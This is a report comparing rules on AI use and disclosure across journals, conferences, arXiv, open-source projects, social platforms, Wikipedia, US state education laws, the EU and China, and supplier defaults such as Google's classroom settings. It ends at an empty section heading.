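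Suppose a Brazilian biologist has written a paper in English and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling and grammar, then to restructure several clumsy paragraphs without adding ideas. The table shows what she would have to declare.

| Rule | Spelling and grammar | Restructured paragraphs | Where to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE recommendations | Acceptable use, with no clear exemption from disclosure | Declare | Cover letter and the relevant section of the paper |
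| Elsevier | No declaration | Declare | Separate AI statement, printed with the article |
| Springer Nature | Declare | Declare | AI Use Declaration at the end of the paper |
| A Cambridge University Press journal | No declaration | Declare, if the AI supplies more than brief phrases | In the manuscript |
| *American Journal of Political Science* | Declare | Declare | One footnote, matching a questionnaire at submission |

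All five rules would let her submit the paper and would probably have her disclose the restructuring, but they differ on grammar corrections. Cambridge University Press's *Preparing your materials* exempts basic spelling and language checks and the addition of single words or brief phrases. The AJPS policy requires authors to declare any AI tool that edited their text. Oxford expects authors to be open about "any significant use", so the biologist would have to judge whether her corrections were significant.

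Elsevier's main policy exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, but its answers to authors' questions describe the exempt tools as the checkers built into word processors. A chatbot that corrects grammar can easily rewrite the sentence as well. Elsevier also exempts AI features in specialist assistive technology if disabled authors use them solely for accessibility.

Springer Nature has reversed its position on whether authors should declare "AI assisted copy editing". Its earlier policy page, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, said they did not need to, but the current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says they should. The new policy sorts uses by risk into green (permitted), amber (permitted with care) and red (not permitted). *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) lists polishing the language as green and extensive copy editing as amber. For green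 uses, it says only that disclosure "enhances trust and transparency", which is weaker than a requirement. One answer on the publisher's guidance page directs authors to the AI Use Declaration, another directs them to the methods section, and a separate list asks for tool versions, dates and prompts. Careful authors would probably follow the strictest of these instructions, though busy authors might not notice them.

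The reversal matters because publishers had been fairly close on this point. STM's 2023 guidelines advised that authors need not disclose AI tools that merely refine, correct or format their text. The *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025) similarly exempted tools for spelling, grammar and general editing from disclosure. Research Information's *Wiley guidelines “give researchers clear path forward” in AI use* describes newer Wiley guidance that gives researchers examples of when and how to disclose both drafting and editing. Publishers still share the core rule, but they have begun to diverge on the editing exemption that many of them attached to it.

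There are reasonable arguments for and against the exemption. Correcting grammar doesn't change the argument or data, and if everyone declares it, readers will struggle to find the declarations that matter. Requiring a declaration also places the greatest burden on researchers who write in a second language, and some readers may hold it against them. On the other hand, nobody has found a clear line between correcting a sentence and rewriting it, and authors don't need one if they must declare everything. In Oxford's survey, 45 per cent of researchers used AI to edit the write-up of their work, so publishers disagree about one of the most common uses of AI.

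Publishers differ less over AI in the research itself. If the biologist had used the chatbot to write the code that analysed her data, both Elsevier and Springer Nature would expect her to describe this in the methods section. Elsevier asks for the name, version and developer of any AI tool that forms part of the research method. It also advises authors to keep records of their AI use during writing, such as prompts, outputs and tracked changes. Only 36 per cent of the researchers in Oxford's survey kept records of AI use during their research.

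### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Publishers could disagree about what to allow and still use the same names for things. In September 2025 an STM working group tried to supply the names. Its members included staff of Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Cambridge University Press. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025) divides AI assistance into nine activities:

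- refining the language of the manuscript
- writing or drafting its content
- translating it
- making images for illustration only
- formatting the data it reports
- producing graphs and other visualizations of results
- tidying the code it reports
- gathering references
- presenting AI-generated content as though it were original research data.

STM suggests that publishers decide, for each activity, whether authors may do it, whether they must declare it to editors and whether readers should see the declaration. But the working group said it did not aim to harmonize publishers' policies, because expectations may vary between fields. Two publishers could adopt all nine categories and set opposite rules for each.

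The categories would not settle the biologist's case either. STM places grammar checkers under refining the language, and tools that "significantly expand on or rewrite text" under drafting. Her restructured paragraphs could count as refining or drafting, depending on how "significantly" is read. The classification also excludes AI use in the research process, including generating new analysis code.

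The World Conference on Research Integrity is developing a global reporting standard for AI disclosure with the support of COPE, STM, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy. *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), the project core team's article in The Scholarly Kitchen, gives inconsistent norms as the reason for the project. According to the World Conference on Research Integrity (2026), the standard should cover every research task that might influence results, interpretation or reporting, and every kind of AI tool that could contribute.

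The International Science Council (2026) set out a timetable of three consultations. The first, up to February 2026, was about what form a disclosure should take. The second, on what researchers should disclose, was due to run from April to August but ran from July to October. The third, at the end of 2026, is to refine a draft called the Vancouver Standard. As of early December the standard was unfinished, and publishers had meanwhile rewritten their own policies. They may now have to revise those policies again or press for a standard that matches them. COPE and STM are among the standard's backers, which would at least make it easier to get the finished text adopted by journals.

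Medical researchers have instead turned to reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must contain. *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools*, by Luo, Tham and colleagues, presents one called GAMER for generative AI in medical research. Another project, CANGARU (short for ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence Natural Large Language Models for Accountable Reporting and Use), began in 2023 and aimed to reach a consensus that would serve all disciplines. It was still in development after GAMER appeared, and no final version seems to have come out by late 2026. A checklist can make disclosures easier to compare, but it is binding only where journals require it.

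### Machine-learning conferences and arXiv

The main machine-learning conferences are outside medical publishing, but their rules share the same core as the medical editors' rules and are also split over language editing. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors to disclose any use of a language model, even to improve grammar and wording, both in the paper and on the submission form. NeurIPS, in its 2025 checklist, required authors to declare a language model only if it was an important, original or non-standard part of the research method, and exempted writing, editing and formatting. For 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) allowed authors to use AI in writing and research, held them responsible for the result and did not allow AI to be listed as an author.

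ICML also ran two rules for peer reviewers side by side in 2026. The stricter one banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper. For journals, confidentiality is a further concern. ICMJE requires reviewers to get the authors' permission before uploading a manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality. Elsevier and Springer Nature both let reviewers use suitably private AI tools for support, provided the assessment remains the reviewer's own.

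The preprint server arXiv posts papers without peer review. Since January 2023 it has required authors to report significant use of text-generating tools in line with the standards of their field, barred listing the tools as authors, and held each author responsible for the whole paper. Its volunteer moderators check submissions only briefly, and they were strained by a flood of papers that were easy to write with AI. In October 2025 arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review.

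Thomas Dietterich, who chairs that section, announced a harsher measure in May 2026. Authors whose papers contain incontrovertible evidence that nobody checked the AI's output, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to the user, face a one-year ban from arXiv. After that, they can post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. Because the penalty is based on authors' responsibility for their papers, arXiv can impose it without determining how much of the text AI wrote or whether the authors disclosed using it.

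## How platforms and open-source projects write and revise their rules

ArXiv's moderators adopted harsher rules because AI had made papers much quicker to write than to check. Open-source software projects and websites that publish their users' work have the same problem, but no body like ICMJE writes recommendations for all of them. Most draft their own rules, often in public, and change them as the checking work increases.

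Contributors to an open-source project usually propose a change to its code by opening a pull request on the code-hosting site GitHub. The project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, read the proposal and accept or reject it. Coding agents, AI systems that can write, run and submit code with little supervision, have made these proposals much easier to produce. GitHub hosted about 1 billion commits (saved changes to code) in 2025 and expects more than 14 billion in 2026.

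### Cheap submissions and scarce reviewers

Suppose a maintainer has ten hours a week to review pull requests, and each takes an hour. Ten arrive every week, and six are good enough to accept. AI then raises the weekly number to 40, of which 12 are good. The maintainer still has time for only ten. If she cannot tell in advance which are good, she will accept about three, half as many as before, even though contributors now send twice as many good ones.

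Telling them apart in advance has also become harder, because neat code and thorough descriptions are no longer reliable signs of effort. Maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, complained of AI-assisted submissions that "looked really neat, and did nothing it said it did". *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) found similar complaints throughout the AI rules and discussions of 67 prominent open-source projects and communities. In one case, a developer submitted 19,000 lines written with Claude Code to Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and more than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban.

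Many projects responded by making contributors do more of the work before review. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to paste in the results of tests they have run. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, accepts only pull requests that address an issue already on the project's list. Jaeger, a tool for monitoring software, limits how many pull requests a newcomer can have open at once.

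A few projects went further. The data-transfer tool curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws because the money encouraged people to invent flaws. The drawing tool tldraw stopped accepting outside pull requests until GitHub offers better ways to manage them. The programming language Zig, which bans AI contributions, moved from GitHub to Codeberg, a smaller host. It expected fewer violations there because GitHub had been heavily promoting its AI features.

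Yang and colleagues classed 14 of the 67 projects as prohibitionist, and several of these worried more about copyright than about the work of reviewing contributions. QEMU, which imitates computer hardware in software, declines AI-generated code because the law has not settled who owns it. Another 40 projects accepted AI help under special conditions, such as disclosure or human review, and the remaining 13 applied their usual quality standards whether or not a contributor had used AI. A project's type did not reliably predict its approach.

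### Agreement on permission, less on conditions

A larger comparison covers 281 policies. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub (a repository holds a project's files) and found policies in 245 of them, or about 12 per cent. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organizations, including the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation. The search would have missed rules that a project keeps on its own website.

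| Use of AI for | Permitted or encouraged | Forbidden | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code contributions | 83.3% | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| Communication with maintainers | 14.6% | 27.8% | 57.7% |
| Issues, bug reports and security reports | 16.7% | 14.6% | 68.7% |

Maintainers who welcome AI-written code often don't want to discuss it with a chatbot. Under the policy of DuckDB, a database system, maintainers may hide comments they believe AI wrote.

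Permission to use AI usually comes with conditions. Of the 281 policies, 67.3 per cent require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, and 43.4 per cent make the human contributor accountable for it. Nearly half (48.8 per cent) require contributors to disclose AI use, while 46.6 per cent do not mention disclosure and 4.6 per cent explicitly make it optional. Contributors to ClickHouse, another database system, need not disclose AI use because the project considers AI a normal tool, like a keyboard.

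Two policies picked at random from the 281 would take the same position on AI-written code about 72 per cent of the time. They would match on disclosure about 46 per cent of the time, and in nearly half of those matches neither policy would mention disclosure. Most projects with a policy therefore agree that contributors may use AI, but contributors can't assume that one project's conditions apply at another.

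In an earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined 118 policies from 1,000 repositories and found that 78 per cent allowed AI-assisted contributions, compared with 83.3 per cent in the larger study. Hora and colleagues conclude only that the figures do not suggest a move towards restriction. The data are not strong evidence that projects are becoming more permissive.

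Differences between the two samples could produce the rise even if no project changed its policy. The second study covered less popular repositories, included the 36 added by hand, and also searched the configuration files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Projects with such files are probably more likely than others to welcome agents. The categories also changed, from policies that "discouraged" AI in the first study to the narrower group that forbade it in the second. As an example of discouragement, the first study quoted a statement by Mastodon, which makes social networking software, that it generally does not encourage AI-assisted contributions.

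The gap is also small. If the two samples were separate random draws, a difference of about five points would appear by chance about one time in five.

### A label that some projects require and others forbid

Projects can agree on disclosure and still give contributors opposite instructions, as their rules on labelling commits show. Each commit has a short message, which may end with standard lines called trailers. The "Co-authored-by" trailer traditionally credits a second programmer by name. Some coding agents add this trailer by default and list themselves as the co-author.

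Suppose a programmer uses one of these agents to fix a bug in each of five projects and leaves the default label in place.

| Project | Rule for contributors who used AI | Effect of the default label |
|---|---|---|
| Kafka (data streaming) | Add "Co-Authored-By", "Generated-by" or a similar trailer | Meets the rule |
| Keras (machine learning) | Disclose AI use in the pull request description | Not enough |
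| Nextcloud (file sharing) | Disclose AI use in the description and add "Assisted-by" to each affected commit | Not enough |
| RustPython (a version of Python) | Name the tool and the extent of its help in both places, using "Assisted-by" and not "Co-authored-by" | Breaks the rule |
| Requests (web requests in Python) | Remove any AI co-author tags | Breaks the rule |

One format might satisfy all five policies. If the programmer replaced the default label with an "Assisted-by" line and described the AI's help in the pull request, she would meet the rules of Kafka, Keras, Nextcloud and RustPython. Requests would probably accept it too, because the line does not present the tool as a co-author, though its maintainers might read their rule more strictly. But she would have to read all of the policies to learn this, and then override her software's default.

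The objection to the co-author label resembles the journals' refusal to list AI as an author. The Requests project tells contributors to remove the tags and take full ownership of every line, and both instructions appear to serve the same purpose. A second objection is commercial. The Linux kernel's developers recently stopped requiring contributors to name the AI model in commit messages, because they did not want to give software companies free advertising.

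Disclosure helps reviewers see where to look harder, and it could help a project trace code that a model had reproduced from its training data. The model's name would help with the tracing, so the kernel's developers gave up some information by leaving it out to avoid advertising.

Projects also disagree about where and when contributors should disclose AI use. Although 137 policies require disclosure, Hora and colleagues found only 105 mentions of a place for it, mostly the pull request description, so at least 32 policies specify no place. Some projects require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" use. The game engine Godot is unusually precise. It presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise.

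### Social media companies extend their old rules

Social media companies seldom read posts before they appear, so their rules depend more on automated detection and user reports. Many also have a commercial interest in AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 17 offered their own AI tools to users, such as image generators and writing assistants.

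The researchers collected 2,518 web pages from the platforms and looked for statements about users' AI-generated content. They found explicit rules at 27 platforms. The other 13 had general rules on matters such as fraud and harassment, which also apply to AI-generated posts.

| Approach to users' AI-generated content | Platforms (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Applies existing content rules to it | 25 |
| Requires, encourages or adds labels | 18 |
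| Limits earnings from it | 6 |
| Adds special restrictions on posting it | 5 |

The apparent consensus among the 27 platforms is partly due to common ownership. Facebook, Instagram and Threads all belong to Meta and share many of their rules, so the 27 platforms have at most 25 separate rule-makers. Most platforms had also already banned impersonation, scams and non-consensual sexual images, so extending existing rules required little new agreement.

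Platforms agree less on labels. YouTube requires creators to disclose AI use when viewers could mistake the result for a real person, place or event. Pixiv, a Japanese art site, requires a label when AI did all or most of the work. A cartoon landscape made entirely by AI would need a label on Pixiv but not on YouTube. If an artist used AI to add a realistic fire to a real street scene, YouTube would require disclosure, and Pixiv probably would not. YouTube's rule is meant to prevent deception, while Pixiv's separates human art from machine-made art.

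Only nine platforms defined AI-generated content or related terms. Few platforms had rules about ownership or pay, and those that did were mostly sites for creative work or shared knowledge. The publishing site Medium bars AI-generated writing from its paid programme, and the music service SoundCloud told users it could approve AI-made tracks for distribution or payment only if they were made with its partners' tools. Yelp bans AI-written reviews.

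Stack Overflow first banned AI-generated answers because many were wrong. The ban was still in place in 2025, but the site's help pages had added another reason. They said that anyone who wanted an answer from AI could already have asked for one, so posting it on the site served little purpose. This reason would apply even to correct answers.

These findings describe one period in 2025, and some platforms have changed their rules since. Gao and colleagues note that Spotify, a music service outside their sample, has introduced separate disclosures for AI use in vocals, instruments and post-production. A singer who used AI only to polish the sound can say so without labelling the whole song as AI-made. Most platforms in the study distinguished only between content that involved AI and content that did not. Labelling laws may make some of these formats more similar.

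### Rules that users write for themselves

Reddit leaves most decisions about AI to its communities, called subreddits, whose volunteer moderators write the rules. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. The share with a rule on AI rose from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent overall, and from 8.4 to 17.1 per cent among the largest 1 per cent of subreddits.

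Large communities probably wrote AI rules more often because they receive more posts, which means more work for moderators. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because art and celebrity subreddits made up about a third of those with AI rules and only 6 per cent of those that had rules but none on AI. Their members post many images, and their moderators often justified the rules by citing concerns about quality and authenticity. Support groups were less likely to have an AI rule.

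Of the 4,458 individual AI rules in the study, 55 per cent were outright bans, 24 per cent were bans with exceptions and 18 per cent required disclosure. A rule could combine a ban with a disclosure requirement. Bans are much more common on Reddit than in open-source projects. A moderator can write a ban in one line. An art community may also lose what its members value if AI makes the pictures, whereas a bug fix works equally well whether a person or AI wrote it.

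Even communities on the same subject have different AI rules. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) covers 57 art communities, of which 24 banned AI images and the other 33 did not mention AI in their rules. The sample did not include communities devoted to AI art. According to *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026), r/aianimeart accepts only AI-generated submissions, and r/aiArt forbids members from questioning whether someone made an image with AI. Counting the subreddits that have an AI rule would therefore group r/aianimeart with communities that ban AI images.

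Wikipedia's editors also write their own rules, separately for each language. In March 2026, editors of the English edition voted 44 to 2 to ban the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, according to *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026) by Notabilias, a company that advises on Wikipedia submissions. The ban was still in force in October, but editors may use a model to copyedit if they review the result and it adds no new content. IBTimes UK's headline, *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), therefore overstates the ban.

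The rule followed more than two years of work by a volunteer group, WikiProject AI Cleanup, which checks whether the sources cited in suspect articles support the text. *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) gives the example of an entry on a beetle, *Estola albosignata*, that cited real but irrelevant German and French sources. The French one was about a different species. An AI system can add such a citation in seconds, but a volunteer has to find and read the source, perhaps in a foreign language.

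English Wikipedia also lets administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs of machine generation, but a high score from a detection program is not enough. This protects human writers whom the software misjudges but makes more work for volunteers.

Other language editions are at different stages. Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May 2026, as InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) reports. Its editors may use AI to proofread their own text, and to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully. The Chinese edition has begun to organize its own cleanup, but some of its project pages were still placeholders in October.

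### Learning, competition or the same pressure

Open-source projects offer the best chance to see why institutions revise their rules, because GitHub keeps a public history of each file. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy in the 10,000 most popular repositories. Projects created eight of the files in 2025 and 84 in 2026, and had revised 51 per cent of the 92 at least once by the time of the study. That share is likely to rise, since most of the files were less than a year old. The median length of the revised files rose from 45 lines to 50.

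The 92 files had 196 commits, and 31 of the commit messages clearly explained the change. Eight concerned quality controls, seven disclosure, five human accountability and five the visibility of the policy. Three restricted AI use and three extended the policy to new activities. Examples include "defend against AI-slop" (low-quality material that AI produces in bulk) and "require proof that AI-assisted PRs actually work". Most of these changes tightened or clarified conditions, but at least one project loosened them. NetBox, a tool for keeping records of computer networks, dropped its ban on AI-generated pull requests and added instructions for coding agents.

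Maintainers consult one another's policies and those of larger foundations. Yang and colleagues found 30 of their 67 cases by following links from discussions and rule changes in the first 37. Some maintainers also copy other projects' rules. Ghostty, a program for typing commands to a computer, has the rule "All AI usage in any form must be disclosed". RustPython's policy has the same sentence, and its next one differs from Ghostty's mainly in the tools it names. RustPython then added its own instruction on trailers, so the copied rule became the starting point for a different one.

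Other sentences also appear in more than one policy. The Python tool uv and the programming aid rust-analyzer both "require a human in the loop who understands the work". The policies of the Python libraries Requests and attrs both contain the line "Absolutely no unsupervised agentic tools like OpenClaw" (OpenClaw is an autonomous agent). But copied wording is weak evidence of learning in Shipan and Volden's sense, since a project could equally be imitating a respected one.

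A project that feared losing contributors to a rival would probably relax its rules, or at least mention the rival when it changed them. None of the 31 commits with a stated reason does so. The commit messages are only a few words long, and maintainers may have discussed rivals elsewhere, but projects with more submissions than they can review also seem to have little reason to compete for contributors.

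A different form of competition is harder to rule out. If one project bans careless contributors and they move to another, the second project has to tighten its rules too. To test this, researchers would need to check whether projects tighten their rules soon after similar projects do, and whether the submissions they receive rose in between. Nobody appears to have done so.

Much of the timing of these revisions may have nothing to do with other projects' rules. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that nearly 30 per cent of GitHub projects, and 76 per cent of new ones, used coding agents by early 2026, so thousands of maintainers met the same problem within months. The messages about slop and unproven code suggest that many were responding to their own experience. The best-supported explanation is that maintainers revised their rules in response to the submissions they received, sometimes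 borrowing other projects' wording.

Competition probably matters more to commercial platforms, which need users and creators to earn money, and it could push their rules apart. Medium describes itself as a home for human storytelling, so limiting AI writing helps distinguish it from its rivals, while a company that offers an AI image generator has a reason to welcome AI-generated images. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a single set of pages from 2025 cannot show whether one platform changed its rules in response to another.

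Some projects have begun to share enforcement as well as wording. Ghostty's maintainers put people who submit careless AI work on a public list, which blocks them from contributing to the project again. Other projects may use the same list, so someone on it could lose access to projects with quite different rules.

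## What laws, regulators and suppliers make uniform

Open-source maintainers borrow one another's AI rules by choice and can drop them at any time. School districts, universities and commercial platforms have less freedom, because they answer to legislatures, regulators or funders and rely on software that other companies control. These outside bodies can require an institution to have a rule but leave its contents open, or they can specify what the rule must allow, forbid or disclose. The first kind of requirement can lead more institutions to adopt policies without making those policies any more alike, so a rise in the number of policies is weak evidence of convergence.

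### State laws that require a policy

Tennessee acted first. A March 2024 act requires every local school board, charter school and higher education institution to adopt a policy on AI use by students, teachers and staff, according to the Tennessee Department of Education's *2024 Legislative Report* (2024). School boards must also report their policies and enforcement plans to the state. The act gave public universities until July 2025 to adopt their policies and encouraged them to work on them together, according to the text in AGORA's *Tennessee SB 1711 (Use of AI Technology by Students)*.

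Ohio followed in 2025 with a law that prescribes even less. The Ohio Revised Code's *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required the state education department to write a model policy and every school district to adopt a policy of some kind by 1 July 2026. Districts "may adopt" the model. The section does not list any required contents or set a penalty for missing the deadline, so a district could comply with a one-line policy that either bans AI or permits it freely.

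Ohio's law may still bring districts' wording together, because copying the state's model policy is the easiest way to comply. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce told districts in *Department releases model policy for artificial intelligence in education* (2026) that they could use the text as written or adapt it. Nobody seems to have counted how many did each. The law firm KJK warned in *Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) that adopting the model would make a district compliant but would not alone make it safe, and saw the widest gap in special education.

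By summer 2026, seven states had laws requiring districts to have an AI policy, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Artificial Intelligence AI Guidelines* (2026) and FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026). WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026) reports that Florida's Board of Education added its own rule in September.

| State | Duty on school districts | Contents that the state fixes |
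|---|---|---|
| Tennessee (2024) | Adopt a policy and report it | Must cover instruction and assignments |
| Arkansas (2025) | Adopt a policy, like other public bodies | A human employee makes any final decision |
| Ohio (2025) | Adopt a policy by 1 July 2026 | None |
| Idaho (2026) | Adopt a policy | Must follow a state framework |
| Maryland (2026) | Adopt a policy within 120 days of state guidance and name an AI coordinator | Must follow the guidance |
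| Oklahoma (2026) | Adopt a policy before the 2027–28 school year | Must follow state guidance and several rules in the act |
| Virginia (2026) | Adopt and enforce a policy | Must follow state guidance |
| Florida (2026, board rule) | Add AI requirements to internet safety policies | Parents must opt in |

The newer laws do more to shape what local policies say. All four 2026 statutes tie local policies to a state framework or state guidance, so documents that began as advice can now bind districts indirectly. For example, a sentence that a state borrowed from TeachAI's template could be backed by statute when it reaches a district.

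Such mandates are still unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (New Mexico LESC, 2026), a briefing by legislative staff, counted 24 states with some law on AI in education by May 2026, but many of those laws deal with matters such as coursework. *States and AI* (Harrison and Dusseault, 2026), from the Center on Reinventing Public Education at Arizona State University, found that 16 of 20 states that had moved early on AI had issued guidance, none of it binding. *Leading Through Uncertainty* (Harrison, Pangelinan and Dusseault, 2026), a later survey for the same center, found that only seven of 28 states and territories had issued or planned regulations or mandates. Many officials said they had neither the authority to order districts to act nor the staff to enforce an order.

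A bill introduced in West Virginia in 2026 sought to address weak enforcement by having the state board write model policies, which would automatically apply in any district that had not adopted a compliant policy by July 2027. Some universities similarly set a default rule for students whose instructors have not stated one.

### Laws that settle the contents

The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026) requires AI policies in schools and specifies some of their contents. Each policy must name the staff who approve AI tools, set out permitted and prohibited uses, and provide for periodic review. The act also forbids schools to use AI as the primary basis for grading, discipline or promotion, and requires districts to send parents a yearly list of every AI tool, its vendor and the data it collects. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that Owasso, near Tulsa,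 approved its policy on 13 July, more than a year ahead of the deadline.

States can regulate the same issue with opposite defaults. Oklahoma lets parents opt a child out of AI tools that pupils use directly, while Florida requires parents to opt in before a child uses such tools for instruction (Saunders, 2026, *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*). If a parent never returns the form, the child may use the tool in Oklahoma but not in Florida. The laws therefore make districts within each state more alike but the two states more different.

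The federal government has instead tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge those that conflict with White House policy, and encouraged agencies to consider making grants conditional on states not passing such laws. States still passed four statutes with school mandates in 2026.

China has gone furthest in prescribing platforms' rules. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require companies that generate AI content to add a label people can see or hear and another in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads. They mark a post as AI-generated if they find the hidden label, as possibly AI-generated if they don't find it but the user declares AI use, and as suspected if they only detect traces of AI. Users must declare AI content, and nobody may remove or forge a label to deceive others. Large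 Chinese platforms therefore share three categories, whereas the 40 platforms that Gao and colleagues studied each decided where to draw the line.

The European Union's AI Act requires visible labels in fewer cases. From 2 August 2026, companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can identify it as AI-generated, unless the system only assists with standard editing. Legislators agreed in May 2026 to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. That exception resembles the journals' principle that human authors answer for the whole paper.

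If a professional illustrator posted a cartoon landscape made entirely with AI, China would require a visible label on it. In the EU, the company behind the image generator would have to mark the file, but the illustrator would not have to tell viewers. If she added a realistic AI fire to a photograph of a real street, she would have to disclose it in both places. The EU's disclosure rule is thus close to YouTube's, while China's is closer to that of the art site Pixiv.

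Neither law determines whether a student may keep an AI-drafted paragraph in an essay. The education provisions of the EU's Act cover institutions' own use of AI. They classify systems that decide admissions, evaluate learning or monitor tests for cheating as high-risk, and they require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the agreement of May 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. A ban on inferring students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. A detector that a university runs on take-home essays may fall outside the high-risk category, because the wording on cheating covers behaviour during tests.

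In 2025, China's education ministry issued guidelines advising schools that primary pupils should not use open-ended generative tools on their own, and that pupils should not submit AI output as their own work. American states rarely give such specific advice.

### Regulators, funders and accreditors

A regulator can press universities to change without writing their rules. In mid-2024, Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), which registers the country's universities, asked every higher education provider for an action plan on the risks generative AI posed to the integrity of its degrees. TEQSA's guidance focuses on assessment. In 2025 it described several ways to reform assessment, such as redesigning it across a whole degree or securing at least one assessment in every unit, and let each university choose.

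The 20 Australian universities Poudyal examined were all regulated by TEQSA, yet in July 2026 they had four different rules on a disclosed AI-drafted paragraph. TEQSA's request for plans therefore did not produce a common rule on student conduct. That is a weak criticism of TEQSA, because it was asking universities to make their assessments trustworthy, and a supervised exam does that whatever the default rule on AI use is.

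Research funders do set specific rules on AI use, and they agree more about reviewers than about applicants. Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to write critiques. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools it has not approved, and a group of British funders including Wellcome adopted a similar restriction in 2023. All of these funders restrict reviewers to protect confidentiality, as journals do.

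The funders' rules for applicants differ. Since 25 September 2025 the NIH has refused to treat an application "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas, so a researcher who has a chatbot draft her research plan risks rejection. The NSF encourages applicants to state how they used AI but does not require it. The British funders, including Wellcome, ask applicants to acknowledge any use of AI.

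The NIH also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. The limit is easier to enforce than the rule on AI text, because officials can count applications without working out who wrote them. Some open-source projects similarly capped newcomers' open pull requests.

Accreditors could be powerful enforcers in the United States, where a college needs their approval before its students can receive federal aid. So far they have mostly relied on older duties. Federal regulations already require accreditors to make colleges verify that the student who registers for an online course is the one who takes part in it. An AI agent that completes the coursework would make that harder to verify. When the accreditor SACSCOC, whose members are mainly southern colleges, published guidance on AI in late 2024, it addressed the use of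 AI in the accreditation process and included no rule about student essays.

### Contracts, age limits and product defaults

Suppliers can standardize what pupils use without a rule from any public body. Some of the limits they set stem from legal requirements. US law requires online services to get parental consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. OpenAI's terms have long set 13 as the minimum age for ChatGPT and required a parent's permission for users under 18. Pupils who follow the terms observe these age limits even if their district has never discussed any.

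Contracts have a similar effect. Utah negotiated statewide contracts for AI tools at reduced or no cost and partly centralized the checks on data privacy. Rhode Island offered every district Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, free for two school years. Districts under such deals can still write different rules, but many of those rules will cover the same product. Harrison and colleagues warn that vendors have more staff and marketing money than state agencies, so vendors' training may shape how teachers use AI.

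Google gave the clearest example in the second half of 2026. Its Classroom platform has 150 million users worldwide, and Google is by far the largest supplier of education technology to American schools (Ortutay, 2026, *Google will block search access for schools that ban AI use*). Until August, schools could turn on its Gemini chatbot only for students aged 18 or over. That month, Google switched Gemini on for many younger pupils. After an outcry, it announced on 3 November that its AI tools would be off for school pupils until administrators turned them on.

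Google's November announcement also covered its search engine, which will be off for all school pupils' accounts until an administrator enables it (Schwartz, 2026, *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*). Search now includes AI Overviews, AI-written summaries above the results, and schools cannot enable Search without them. Reports that Google will cut off search for schools that block AI are therefore accurate in effect. The change had not yet happened in mid-November, when *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) described parents and educators as frustrated and unsure of the company's motives.

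Google's education chief, Chris Phillips, presented the new controls as a way to give schools a say over AI in their classrooms. A critic quoted in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) thought the company was trying to force people to use AI. Both descriptions fit the change. Gemini now requires permission by default, which gives administrators more control than they had in August, but a school that wants Google's search engine has to accept AI with it.

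The decision most affects districts with restrictive policies, some of which are new. Merod (2026) called the months before it *A summer of AI bans in schools*. A district that bans generative AI in its elementary schools must now lift part of the ban, send pupils to another search engine or go without one. The bundle also weakens the most common local rule, which lets the teacher decide how AI is used. Once an administrator has enabled Search, a pupil looking up a date for a history assignment may see an AI summary even if the teacher allowed no AI.

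Supplier defaults are also easier to change than laws. Google changed its settings for pupils twice in about three months, and a district that wrote its policy in July could not have anticipated either change. Schools can object, as they did in August, or move to a rival, but replacing a district's accounts and laptops takes far longer than changing a setting.

### The case for common rules

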